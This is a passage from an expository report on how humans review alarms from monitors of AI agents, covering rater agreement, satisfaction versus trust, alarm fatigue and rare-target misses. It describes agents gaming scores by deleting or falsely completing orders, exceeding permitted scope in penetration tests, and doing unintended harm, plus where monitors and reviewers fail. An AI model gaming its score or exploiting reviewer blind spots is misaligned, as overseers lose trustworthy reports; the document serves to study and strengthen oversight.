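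Kappa can also be low when reviewers agree on every fact. This could happen if one expert judged Target's 116 alarms by the strict definition and another judged whether they were actionable. If all 65 alarms that met the strict definition were among the 98 actionable ones, the experts would agree on those 65 and on the 18 that neither accepted. That is 72% agreement, but a kappa of only 0.38. More training in reading the evidence wouldn't help them much, since they are answering different questions.

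Experts do better when they all answer the same question, at least in one study of AI agents. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out penetration tests, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. The tasks tempted the agents to go beyond what the user had permitted. Five professional penetration testers then labelled all 4,897 of the agents' actions as inside or outside those limits. For each action, they saw the user's request and everything the agent had done up to that point.

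The testers were unanimous on 88.1% of the actions, and their kappa, calculated with a version for more than two reviewers, was 0.64. The percentage is less impressive than it looks, because the majority judged that only 7.7% of the actions broke the limits, and two people who each flagged that share at random would agree 86% of the time. The testers split on about 580 actions, considerably more than the roughly 380 that the majority called violations. Other studies of rare misbehaviour will probably also find high overall agreement, mostly on obviously harmless cases, with disagreements concentrated around the alarms.

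### What a majority vote conceals

Most of these studies combine several experts' opinions into one label by majority vote. This gives every case an answer and prevents one careless or eccentric reviewer from deciding it. It works well when experts generally agree but occasionally make mistakes.

When experts are divided, the verdict depends much more on who is on the panel. Suppose 60% of all qualified reviewers would confirm an alarm. A randomly chosen panel of three would confirm it by majority vote 65% of the time, and two such panels would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. Expanding the panel to five raises the chance of confirmation only to 68%. The published label would look the same as one on which everyone agreed.

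The label also doesn't show how staff will respond to an alarm in daily work, where one person usually checks each one. If three physicians voted two to one that an alarm was useful, and one of them is on duty when it sounds, there is a one-in-three chance that this physician will dismiss it.

*ScopeBench* (2026) shows how much a majority label can affect a monitor's apparent performance. It compared a language-model monitor's verdicts with those of the five testers on 100 complete runs. The testers were unanimous on only 68, probably because a run of dozens of actions gives them more chances to disagree than a single action does. The majority found no violation in 26 runs, but the monitor flagged nine of these, a false-alarm rate of 35%. One or two testers had also flagged eight of those nine. The monitor raised one false alarm among the 11 runs that all five testers cleared.

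Excusing all eight contested alarms would be too generous, since a monitor that flagged every doubtful case could overwhelm its reviewers, but they still differ from alarms that no expert would support. Reporting the split verdicts separately shows this difference and gives a fairer idea of how well any monitor could do. When Caldwell and colleagues scored each tester against the majority of the other four, the average F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with 1 as a perfect score, was 0.78. The best of the eight models they tried as monitors reached 0.66 against the majority of all five testers. The gap between that model and the average tester is real, but much smaller than the gap between 0.66 and a perfect score.

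A vote can't make up for missing evidence either. Three physicians who had only the cardiac monitor's data might all have wrongly recommended heparin for the bleeding patient.

### Reviews of alarms about AI agents

Jones and colleagues used an automated evaluator to flag runs in which a computer-use agent seemed to have done unintended harm. Three researchers then checked 166 of the flagged runs by answering four questions in order. At the first "no", they ended the review and marked the alarm false.

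| Question | Runs on which all three agreed |
|---|---|
| Did the agent do what the evaluator described? | 94.6% |
| Was it harmful? | 81.2% |
| Was the request realistic and harmless, without steering the agent to the harm? | 85.1% |
| Did the agent plan the action, as opposed to slipping? | 99.0% |

A majority of the three researchers confirmed 79.5% of the alarms, and all three agreed on 70.5% (kappa 0.45). They rarely disagreed about what the agent had done. Most of the difficulty was in judging whether it was harmful and what the user had meant, as with the cleaned-up folder, where everyone can see the deletion but people disagree about the request. The alarms were more reliable when the evaluator rated the harm as serious. The majority rejected five of the 44 alarms it rated high or critical (11%) and 13 of the 42 it rated low or minimal (31%).

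The 79.5% precision is based on a narrow definition of a correct alarm. If an agent meant to save a file and clicked "Delete" by accident, the researchers would reject the alarm at the last question, because they were interested in failures that better accuracy alone wouldn't fix. The user would still have lost the file, so some of the rejected alarms could have been worth acting on. Other features of the study may have raised the figure. More than half of the 166 runs came from scenarios chosen because they had produced severe harm before, and the researchers could see the evaluator's score and explanation, which can sway a reviewer's verdict.

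Planned actions are especially hard to tell from slips when the concern is reward hacking, because an agent's score can exceed its real progress either when it games the scoring or when it does the job badly. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test in which both happen often. An agent had to match orders with their delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could raise that score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work.

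In three scripted runs, each agent scored 100% but had correctly finished only three of six orders. One worked on all six and made mistakes in three, another finished three and marked all six complete, and the third finished three and deleted the rest from the list. To tell manipulation from mistakes, Kezendirane replayed each run, undid any manipulation and recalculated the score. The score dropped to 50% for the two agents that had manipulated it and stayed at 100% for the one that had only made mistakes.

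Kezendirane then had several models monitor 60 runs by a small agent. Of the 58 runs used in the main comparison, 14 contained an attempt to manipulate the score, 35 were honest failures and nine were honest successes. With one set of instructions, a small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 honest failures and four honest successes, so 13 of its 37 alarms were correct, a precision of 35%. With other instructions, it raised no false alarms but caught only four attempts. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught nine attempts and raised one false alarm.

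If the user wants to hear about any run that went wrong, the 20 honest failures also count as useful alarms, and the small monitor's precision rises from 35% to 89% (33 out of 37). That is only 5 points better than flagging every run, which would have reached 84% because 49 of the 58 runs had gone wrong in one way or the other. Whenever a study counts more kinds of failure as correct alarms, the base rate rises and high precision becomes easier to get.

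A monitor can also be right for the wrong reason. In another test, the agent padded its list with extra orders and completed those to raise its score, a trick that the monitors' instructions didn't mention. When the small monitor could read the full record of actions, it flagged all 25 of these runs and none of 25 honest runs that resembled them, but every explanation it gave was wrong and described things the agent hadn't done. Gemini usually described the padding accurately but flagged none of the runs. A reviewer who scored only the flags would prefer the small monitor. However, someone checking one of its alarms would look for actions that never took place and might well reject a real case. It therefore makes sense to record whether the alarm was right separately from whether its explanation was.

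The replay method can't show whether an agent manipulated its score deliberately. Kezendirane acknowledges that the labels describe behaviour and don't separate a deliberate shortcut from confusion. The difference hardly matters when deciding whether to trust the score, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether the agent was cheating. An expert reading the same trajectory may have no better evidence of intent than the agent's own written reasoning.

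No published study appears to have had domain experts rate both the correctness of an agent monitor's alarms and their own satisfaction with the monitor. Caldwell and colleagues used experienced professionals, but asked them only whether each action was within the limits. The cardiac physicians answered two questions about every alarm, but neither was about satisfaction. To learn whether experts are happier with a more precise agent monitor or with one whose mistakes are easier to dismiss, researchers would have to ask the same reviewers about both correctness and satisfaction.

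## Satisfaction, trust and reliance

A satisfaction rating is a reviewer's score for how useful or pleasant the monitor is, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Collecting it takes one question at the end of a session, while checking the reviewer's verdicts can take weeks. People can easily mistake a high score for evidence that the reviewer trusts the monitor, or that the monitor deserves that trust.

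*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people working with automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as closing a case because the monitor's summary described it as harmless. Trust encourages reliance, but workload, time and company rules also affect what people do. Three invented reviewers illustrate how satisfaction, trust and reliance can vary independently.

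| Reviewer's situation | Satisfaction | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the clear summaries and has caught errors in them, but has no time to open the trajectories | High | Low | High |
| Finds the monitor slow and clumsy, but follows its verdicts because they have been right for months | Low | High | High |
| Likes the monitor and believes its verdicts, but must by company rule investigate every case from scratch | High | High | Low |

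The first reviewer is the most worrying and would rate the monitor highly. A question about trust would reveal the doubts, but only a record of which trajectories the reviewer opened would show reliance on the monitor.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also note that people may have to rely on a system they distrust. They reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, and argue that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on the advice appropriately, accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A reviewer who confirms a false alarm because the monitor raised it is over-relying on the monitor, and one who dismisses a real alarm is under-relying on it. Counting how often reviewers agree with the monitor doesn't measure appropriate reliance, because agreement includes confirming false alarms. Twenty of the 22 studies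 tested novices, so they are weaker evidence about experts.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust can lead people to misuse a system. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

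Trust can also have poor resolution, which Lee and See say happens when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A reviewer's trust would have poor resolution if they rated it four out of five whether the monitor's precision was 44% or 99%.

Specificity describes whether a person's trust differs between parts of a system and adjusts as the system changes. The physicians in the heart-surgery study found alarms about missing laboratory tests useful more often than alarms about missing drugs, so a doctor with well-calibrated trust would treat the two kinds differently. Similarly, a reviewer should reconsider how much to trust the monitor as soon as the company changes the agent's model, because past experience may then be a poor guide. A single trust score for the whole monitor can't show whether a reviewer's trust is specific in either way.

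Hiring people who are sceptical of automation may not help catch more of its failures. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system, but say this needs more research.

### When the alarm sounds and when it is silent

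A reviewer depends on a monitor both by acting when it sounds an alarm and by getting on with other work when it is silent. Alarm researchers call the first compliance and the second reliance, using "reliance" more narrowly than usual.

Ideally, reviewers would respond to an alarm according to its precision, and their confidence when no alarm sounds would depend on the share of silent cases without the problem. In the invented example of 10,000 trajectories, a reviewer should have doubted each alarm but worried very little about any one silent trajectory. Doubling the false alarms from 60 to 120 would cut precision from 40% to 25%, but 99.9% of the silent trajectories would still be harmless.

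False alarms mainly harm how people respond to alarms, because people discover them by responding. Someone who has opened ten alarms and found nothing has a reason to respond slowly to the eleventh. After a miss, people have no reason to doubt the alarms that do sound, but they do have a reason to check cases that raised no alarm, which takes attention away from other work.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left a permitted range, which took some mental arithmetic to notice. One group worked unaided, and the other three had an automated voice that announced these failures. The students with an aid knew whether it was perfect and, if not, which kind of mistake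 it made.

After practice, each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. The perfect aid announced all 40 failures and nothing else. The second aid also caught all 40 but raised 32 false alarms, giving it a precision of 56%. The third raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures, for a recall of 20%.

| | Perfect aid | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond to a real alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
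| Real alarms the students accepted | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Correct silences the students accepted | 93% | 92% | 82% |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as those with the perfect aid. They were even slower than the unaided group, who needed 0.91 seconds on the corresponding trials. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid probably checked the gauge before responding, but they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. Misses had no measurable effect on responses to alarms, but they made students less willing to take the aid's silence to mean that nothing was wrong. Those students caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed.

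However, before any alarm had sounded in a trial, students with the false-alarm-prone aid did worse at the joystick task than those with the perfect aid. They seem to have kept looking at the gauge, although their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses, and may conclude that the aid is generally unreliable. The experiment therefore supports the simple rule for misses, which harmed only students' ease while the aid was silent, but not for false alarms, which harmed both that ease and their response to alarms.

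With about eight students per group, the exact times are uncertain, and a decision that takes a second or two is very different from reading a trajectory. More importantly, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show the students whether they had been right, so they soon learned about the misses, whereas someone reviewing AI agents at work may never learn of one. Reviewers could therefore be quite comfortable working with a monitor that misses a great deal.

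False alarms may also damage trust less when mistakes are easy to see. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most experiments used difficult detection tasks, and cites a study in which easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust. A false alarm that reviewers can dismiss at a glance might not reduce their trust in the monitor for long, but they can recognize a miss as easy only if they learn about it.

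### What a satisfaction rating can show

Reviewers are the best source on whether a monitor's explanations are clear, whether the workload is tolerable and whether they want to keep using it. A good scale ties each score to something the reviewer has experienced. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, asks developers how satisfied they are with an agent's run. A score of 5 means the code is easy to maintain, the run took a reasonable time and the output needs no corrections. A score of 1 means the code would be hard to maintain, the run took far too long or the output needs extensive corrections. Developers also mark the actions they consider unnecessary, so the agent's makers can see what to change.

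Every run they rate completed its task, so the score measures the burden on the developer, while other tests measure success. A scale for monitors could work the same way. The top score might mean that the explanation led the reviewer straight to the relevant action in the trajectory, and the bottom score that the reviewer had to reconstruct the whole run.

Ratings can also show where a tool needs work. *VERA* (2026) describes a dashboard for assessing language-model systems against the EU's AI Act. Nine people gave it an average of 4.36 out of 5 for usefulness, but only 3.89 for finding information and 3.78 for being easy to learn. The lower scores fit the researchers' observation that people who made errors on the dashboard had failed to find a value rather than misread it. The six participants with individual results answered 13 of 36 questions correctly from the raw data and 26 of 36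 with the dashboard, though one got only two of six right even with the dashboard. These results are much better evidence that the dashboard helps than the usefulness rating, which mainly suggests that people would be willing to use it.

### What it cannot show

Reviewers can't rate a monitor's misses if they never saw them. They are also poorly placed to rate the accuracy of their own verdicts, because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses an alarm usually believes the case was harmless.

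A trust score has the same limitation. In *VIGIL* (2026), 23 users of an IT-support agent gave it 4.29 out of 5 for trust, which the researchers take to mean that users found its recommendations reliable. That is reasonable if it describes only the users' opinion. Trust was 4.44 among the 16 users who had sessions where the agent could find no similar past case. The researchers see this as a sign that the agent's own diagnosis is valuable. It could be, but users might also have liked a confident diagnosis that was wrong, and a trust score can't distinguish between the two.

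Ratings also mostly fail to reflect how a monitor performs in rare, severe cases. Suppose 20 reviewers each judge 100 alarms and then rate the monitor, and one alarm in 1,000 concerns a serious intrusion. The 2,000 alarms would include about two of these, so around 18 reviewers would rate the monitor without having seen how it handles a serious intrusion.

### Biases in who rates and when

With few raters, one person's opinion can shift the average score. If individual scores typically vary by about 0.7 points around their average, the mean of nine ratings is uncertain by around half a point either way. The nine ratings of *VERA*'s dashboard are enough to show that it wasn't widely disliked, but too few to rank it reliably against a rival that scored 4.1.

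People who helped build a monitor may find its explanations clearer than a newcomer would, because they know what the explanations are supposed to mean. They also have a stake in its success, and their friends may rate it generously. For *Names Can Hurt* (2026), 24 computer-science students rated a tool that detects software packages invented by language models. They gave it 4.42 out of 5 overall and 4.21 for accuracy, and 21 said they would use it. The students were peers of the intern who ran the survey, and the paper acknowledges that social pressure may have influenced their answers. The accuracy rating is also only their impression, so it can't replace a test against known answers.

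The average rating in the same survey can hide serious problems. One participant's bad experience exposed a problem in the part of the tool that extracts package names, and the developers rewrote that part. The complaint was probably more useful to them than the average of 4.42. If nine reviewers give a monitor 5 and the tenth gives it 1 because it described an intrusion as routine maintenance, the average is still 4.6, and a report that gives only the average would make the monitor look excellent.

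Ratings can depend on when they are collected. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts' ratings of a crime-linking tool improved between sessions although the tool had not changed. The researchers attributed this to growing familiarity. The analysts generally viewed the tool positively, even though they noticed during the study that one of its charts showed incorrect data. Early ratings may be too low because reviewers are still learning the tool. They may also be too high, because reviewers who have judged only 20 alarms have not yet experienced the drop in responsiveness that can follow hundreds.

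### High ratings for wrong answers

Some studies have compared people's ratings with an independent check of whether the work was correct. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, examined a common way of choosing between customer-service agents, in which one language model plays the customer and another scores the conversation. They asked whether satisfaction, which developers often use to validate such scores, corresponds to success.

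The clearest example comes from mathematics tutoring. Eleven players each pass a ball to every other player three times, and the student has to find the total number of passes. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, then congratulated the student on a total of 165. The correct answer is 330, but the conversation received 10 out of 10. People rated 31 of the 50 tutoring conversations at 8 or higher, and 12 of those 31 (38.7%) were verifiably wrong.

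The 38.7% shows that a high rating didn't guarantee a correct answer, but it doesn't establish that ratings were useless, because high-rated conversations could still have been wrong less often than the others. The study's main test makes the necessary comparison. Three people rated 150 customer-service conversations about shopping and air travel, and a mostly automatic check of the final records determined whether the agent had done what the customer asked. Of the 40 conversations with a satisfaction score of at least 5 out of 7, 23 (57.5%) had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150, so a high score gave practically no information about success.

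The raters were careful and consistent, and their scores agreed well (0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), but raters who agree can still all overlook the same thing. Asking whether the agent was helpful didn't work any better, since 63% of the conversations with high helpfulness scores had failed.

Bodhwani and colleagues also deliberately limited an agent by stopping it after six steps. It completed none of its tasks, but its conversations averaged 4.64 out of 7. This was below the 5 that counted as satisfied, yet higher than the average for any of the three configurations the researchers had classed as good. The ranking is uncertain because each configuration contributed only about a dozen conversations, but the result does show that a conversation can seem to be going well until it is cut off.

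The study's design explains part of the gap. The researchers told the three raters to judge how the service felt and showed them only what a customer would see, without the agent's actions in the company's systems. A language model that was shown those actions and told to check whether the agent had resolved the task did better. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed overall, compared with 20.0% of those the model scored highly. Bodhwani and colleagues credit the evidence the model was shown, but it was also given a different question, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A reviewer who reads only a monitor's summary is in much the same position as the three raters, while one who opens the trajectory should be able to do better.

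Seeing the work isn't always enough, though. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the provided checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a billing function that ignored refunds. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

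Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results and missed 43. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same for fixed and missed defects (4.30 and 4.12 in the first round of tasks, 4.22 and 3.94 in the second). Between rounds, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, but there was no sign that their confidence better matched whether they had fixed a defect.

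In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required checks, such as running an example or asking the agent to look over its work. But only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant didn't recognise what it meant. For instance, someone who tested the billing function with a cancelled charge would see the correct result but learn nothing about refunds. Similarly, someone reviewing an alarm could check several things in a trajectory and feel thorough without having looked at the one action that matters.

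Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more informative. The 16 who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed it. Comparing ratings between participants was not useful, because some people give higher scores than others. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and about six on those where they missed one. Time on task includes time spent on the repair, but it separated the two outcomes far better than confidence did.

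Neither study asked anyone to rate a monitor or its alarms, so the results apply to alarm review only by analogy. In both the studies and alarm review, a person judges automated work that looks plausible, often without learning whether the judgement was right. The analogy is weaker for expert reviewers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners.

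*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) covers a task closer to alarm review. In the study, 57 people with some background in AI audited 20 verdicts from a system that detects attacks on drones. The researchers chose cases in which 14 verdicts were right and six were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, another had a dashboard of explanations, and the third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

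| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct judgement when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants trusted the dashboard (4.20) and the chatbot (4.23) almost equally, and rated the chatbot's explanations slightly higher (4.10 against 3.90). Yet chatbot users were much more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the system disagreed. Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy overall, but the chatbot group did about as well as someone who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading them, who would have been right 70% of the time. On ratings alone, the chatbot would have seemed better, even though its users had become worse at catching the system's mistakes, which is a reviewer's main purpose.

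### When reviewers dislike a monitor

Developers still can't ignore satisfaction, because reviewers who dislike a monitor may skim its alarms, ignore them or switch it off, and its accuracy on a test set then matters little. If a monitor has a recall of 90% but its fed-up reviewers open only half of its alarms, more or less at random, at most 45% of the problems will reach a person. A monitor with a recall of 70% whose reviewers open 95% of its alarms would bring them about 67%. False alarms also affect more than reviewers' moods, as OpenAI already restricts its paging because of them.

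*Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared how much users trusted an AI assistant with how they treated its next piece of advice. Users rejected correct advice most often when their trust was low, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.90 in different tasks. They accepted wrong advice more often as trust rose, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78, and did so most when they rated their trust at 9 or 10. These correlations are based on averages at each level of trust, which makes the pattern look tidier than it would for individual users. Still, it suggests that very low and very high trust scores are both reasons to check what reviewers are doing.

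Reviewers will therefore use a monitor only if they are satisfied with it, so a low rating deserves attention even when precision is good. But treating a higher rating as the goal creates a problem, because the easiest way to please reviewers may be to raise the alarm threshold. They would notice immediately that there were fewer alarms to review, but might never hear about the additional misses.

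## Alarm fatigue and its causes

Alarm fatigue is a decline in the attention or response people give to alarms after receiving many of them, especially false ones. Suppose a reviewer opened 90 of every 100 alarms in January but opens only 40 by June, and now misses more of the real problems among those 40. Most people would call this alarm fatigue, but at least four mechanisms could cause it, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

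| Mechanism | What happens | What should restore the response |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A repeated signal stops attracting notice, even if it is accurate | A change in the signal |
| Tiredness and overload | The reviewer runs out of attention or time | Rest, or fewer alarms per person |
| Discounting | The reviewer learns that the alarms are usually wrong and responds less | Higher precision, once the reviewer has noticed it |
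| Rare-target effect | The reviewer looks but overlooks a problem, because problems seldom turn up | More real problems among the cases reviewed |

Although "fatigue" ordinarily means tiredness, reviewers can develop alarm fatigue without being tired. A well-rested reviewer who is told on the first morning that 98% of the alarms are false may start discounting them that same morning.

Formal definitions can mix these mechanisms too. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define alert fatigue, the usual name in security, through three quantities: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, and the loss of accuracy during a shift. If Q(t) is an analyst's accuracy t hours into the shift, the loss is

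ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

Under this definition, fatigue begins when any of the three passes a limit the site has chosen. But only ΔQ measures a decline, so a team that receives 1,000 alerts a day and has time to judge 300 could meet the definition on its first day, while everyone is still fresh and accurate.

### Repetition and overload

In June 2009 two trains collided in Washington, DC, after a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stopped train. The control system had been producing about 8,000 alarms a week about such circuits, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that these would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers. This suggests habituation, but the dispatchers may also have learned that the alarms rarely meant danger, or had no time to follow up so many.

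Habituation is easier to recognise when the alarm is accurate. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a cybersecurity display on a submarine where some alarms are caused by the system as installed and never clear. A notice about outdated printer firmware can appear in the same list as a warning about a rootkit, software that hides an intruder. Sailors can stop noticing the printer notice even though it remains accurate. An experiment could test for habituation by changing how an alarm looks or sounds while keeping its accuracy the same. If people began responding again, at least for a while, habituation would be the likely explanation.

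The evidence for overload is more direct, though its effect is also hard to isolate. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers whose patient monitors had default alarm thresholds with 15 whose monitors had thresholds adjusted to the patients' conditions. The second group had fewer alarms and a significantly higher response rate. Across all 30 providers, the response rate fell as perceived workload rose, with a correlation of −0.54, so perceived workload accounted for about 29% of the variation in response rate.

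But adjusting a threshold to the patient mostly removes alarms that nobody needs to answer, so the second group probably had more precise alarms as well as fewer of them. The group may have responded more because the alarms had become more believable. Splitting the same alarms between two nurses would better isolate the effect of workload, because it halves the number of alarms each nurse handles without changing their precision.

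### Discounting alarms that are usually wrong

Designers often accept false alarms so that a system misses as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this fail-safe approach, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low. Operators then find that most alarms are false, so they trust them less and respond more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

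Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how closely people's responses follow an alarm's reliability. They had 138 students work on a main task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. For example, they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects on response rates.

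Responding less to a less reliable alarm is reasonable, but matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is an odd way to do it. Suppose 25% of alarms are real and a person can't tell which. Responding to a random 25% would be right 62.5% of the time (6.25% from answering real alarms and 56.25% from ignoring false ones), while ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If missing a real alarm is very harmful, responding to every alarm is better than either. Matching makes sense mainly if people have some idea which alarms are real, or if they want to keep checking whether the alarm has improved.

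If reviewers of AI agents also opened alarms at a rate matching the monitor's precision, they would leave about 98% of real alarms unopened when precision was 2%. But Bliss and colleagues did not test rates below 25%, and people may behave differently when almost every alarm is false.

Other experiments have found a weaker link between reliability and response. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants looking for road hazards ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. The paper also cites driving-simulator studies in which people complied at similar rates despite different false-alarm rates. Counting responses may also not show that people discount alarms. Dixon and colleagues' students accepted nearly all the real alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid, but more slowly.

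### Missing what is rare

Even when people respond to an alarm and look at the case, they can overlook what they are looking for, and they do so more often when it is rare. This is called the rare-target effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among other objects on a noisy background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

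Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. One radiologist read each mammogram, and the group missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening.

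The laboratory session lasted about three hours, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the better result. The radiologists knew it was a study and that no patient depended on their answers, but Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. An ideal comparison would change only the share of cancers, but that wasn't possible. Radiologists in a clinic would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with 1% cancers would need thousands of normal mammograms.

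Two different changes could increase misses. A person may become worse at telling targets from non-targets, which researchers call a loss of sensitivity. Or the person may demand more evidence before reporting a target, a shift in the criterion. If H is the share of targets the person reports and F is the share of non-targets the person wrongly reports,

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

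where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. When only the criterion rises, misses go up and wrong reports go down.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion for reporting one became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, so 1.8 may be too high, though the direction of the shift is fairly secure.

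A pure criterion shift explains the mammogram results less well. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. The formulas suggest that if they had only required more evidence before flagging a case, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. With 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, chance could explain the difference, but the clinic may also have made the radiologists less accurate in some other way, perhaps through interruptions or time pressure.

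Their minds may have wandered. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in up to 1,420 displays. A target appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect.

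That is hard to reconcile with Caruso and colleagues' results, because distraction should reduce sensitivity. Feedback may explain part of the difference. Dewis and colleagues never told participants whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found a smaller criterion shift in studies without feedback after each answer. Distraction might therefore cause a larger share of misses when people don't learn whether they were right, as is the case for many alarm reviewers. If so, the rarity of true alarms would also contribute to misses by weakening attention, since a long run of false alarms is boring.

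The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Reviewers may therefore be safe from the effect when a monitor's alarms concern obvious misconduct, but not when the cases are subtle. In the experiments in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more targets when targets were rare, but made about as many wrong reports.

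Some kinds of problem can be rare even in a queue with plenty of real alarms. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise, so rarity might not explain the whole gap. Still, a reviewer who confirms hundreds of cases of reward hacking could be poorly prepared for the one alarm in a thousand about an intrusion.

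### How precision changes the typical mistake

Precision determines how often a reviewer sees a real problem. A reviewer who gets used to giving the common answer will dismiss real problems in a queue where 2% of alarms are real, and accept false alarms in a queue where 95% are.

*Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports both mistakes in the same people. In the experiment, 39 students searched for a T among Ls in blocks where 10%, 50% or 90% of the displays contained a T. When the students had no time limit, they got these results.

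| Displays with a target | Targets missed | Empty displays judged to have a target | Average time to call an empty display empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 1% | 5.4 s |
| 50% | 33% | 10% | 7.0 s |
| 90% | 18% | 28% | 8.7 s |

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found the same in simulated baggage screening. When 98% of bags contained a target, people more often reported targets that weren't there and took much longer to decide that a bag had none. They were no faster at reporting a target, the usual answer, which counts against the idea that they were just pressing the familiar key too quickly.

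Suppose two reviewers each judge 1,000 alarms. They judge every common case correctly, but habit makes them misjudge 30% of the rare ones.

| | Queue that is 2% real | Queue that is 95% real |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 20 | 950 |
| False alarms | 980 | 50 |
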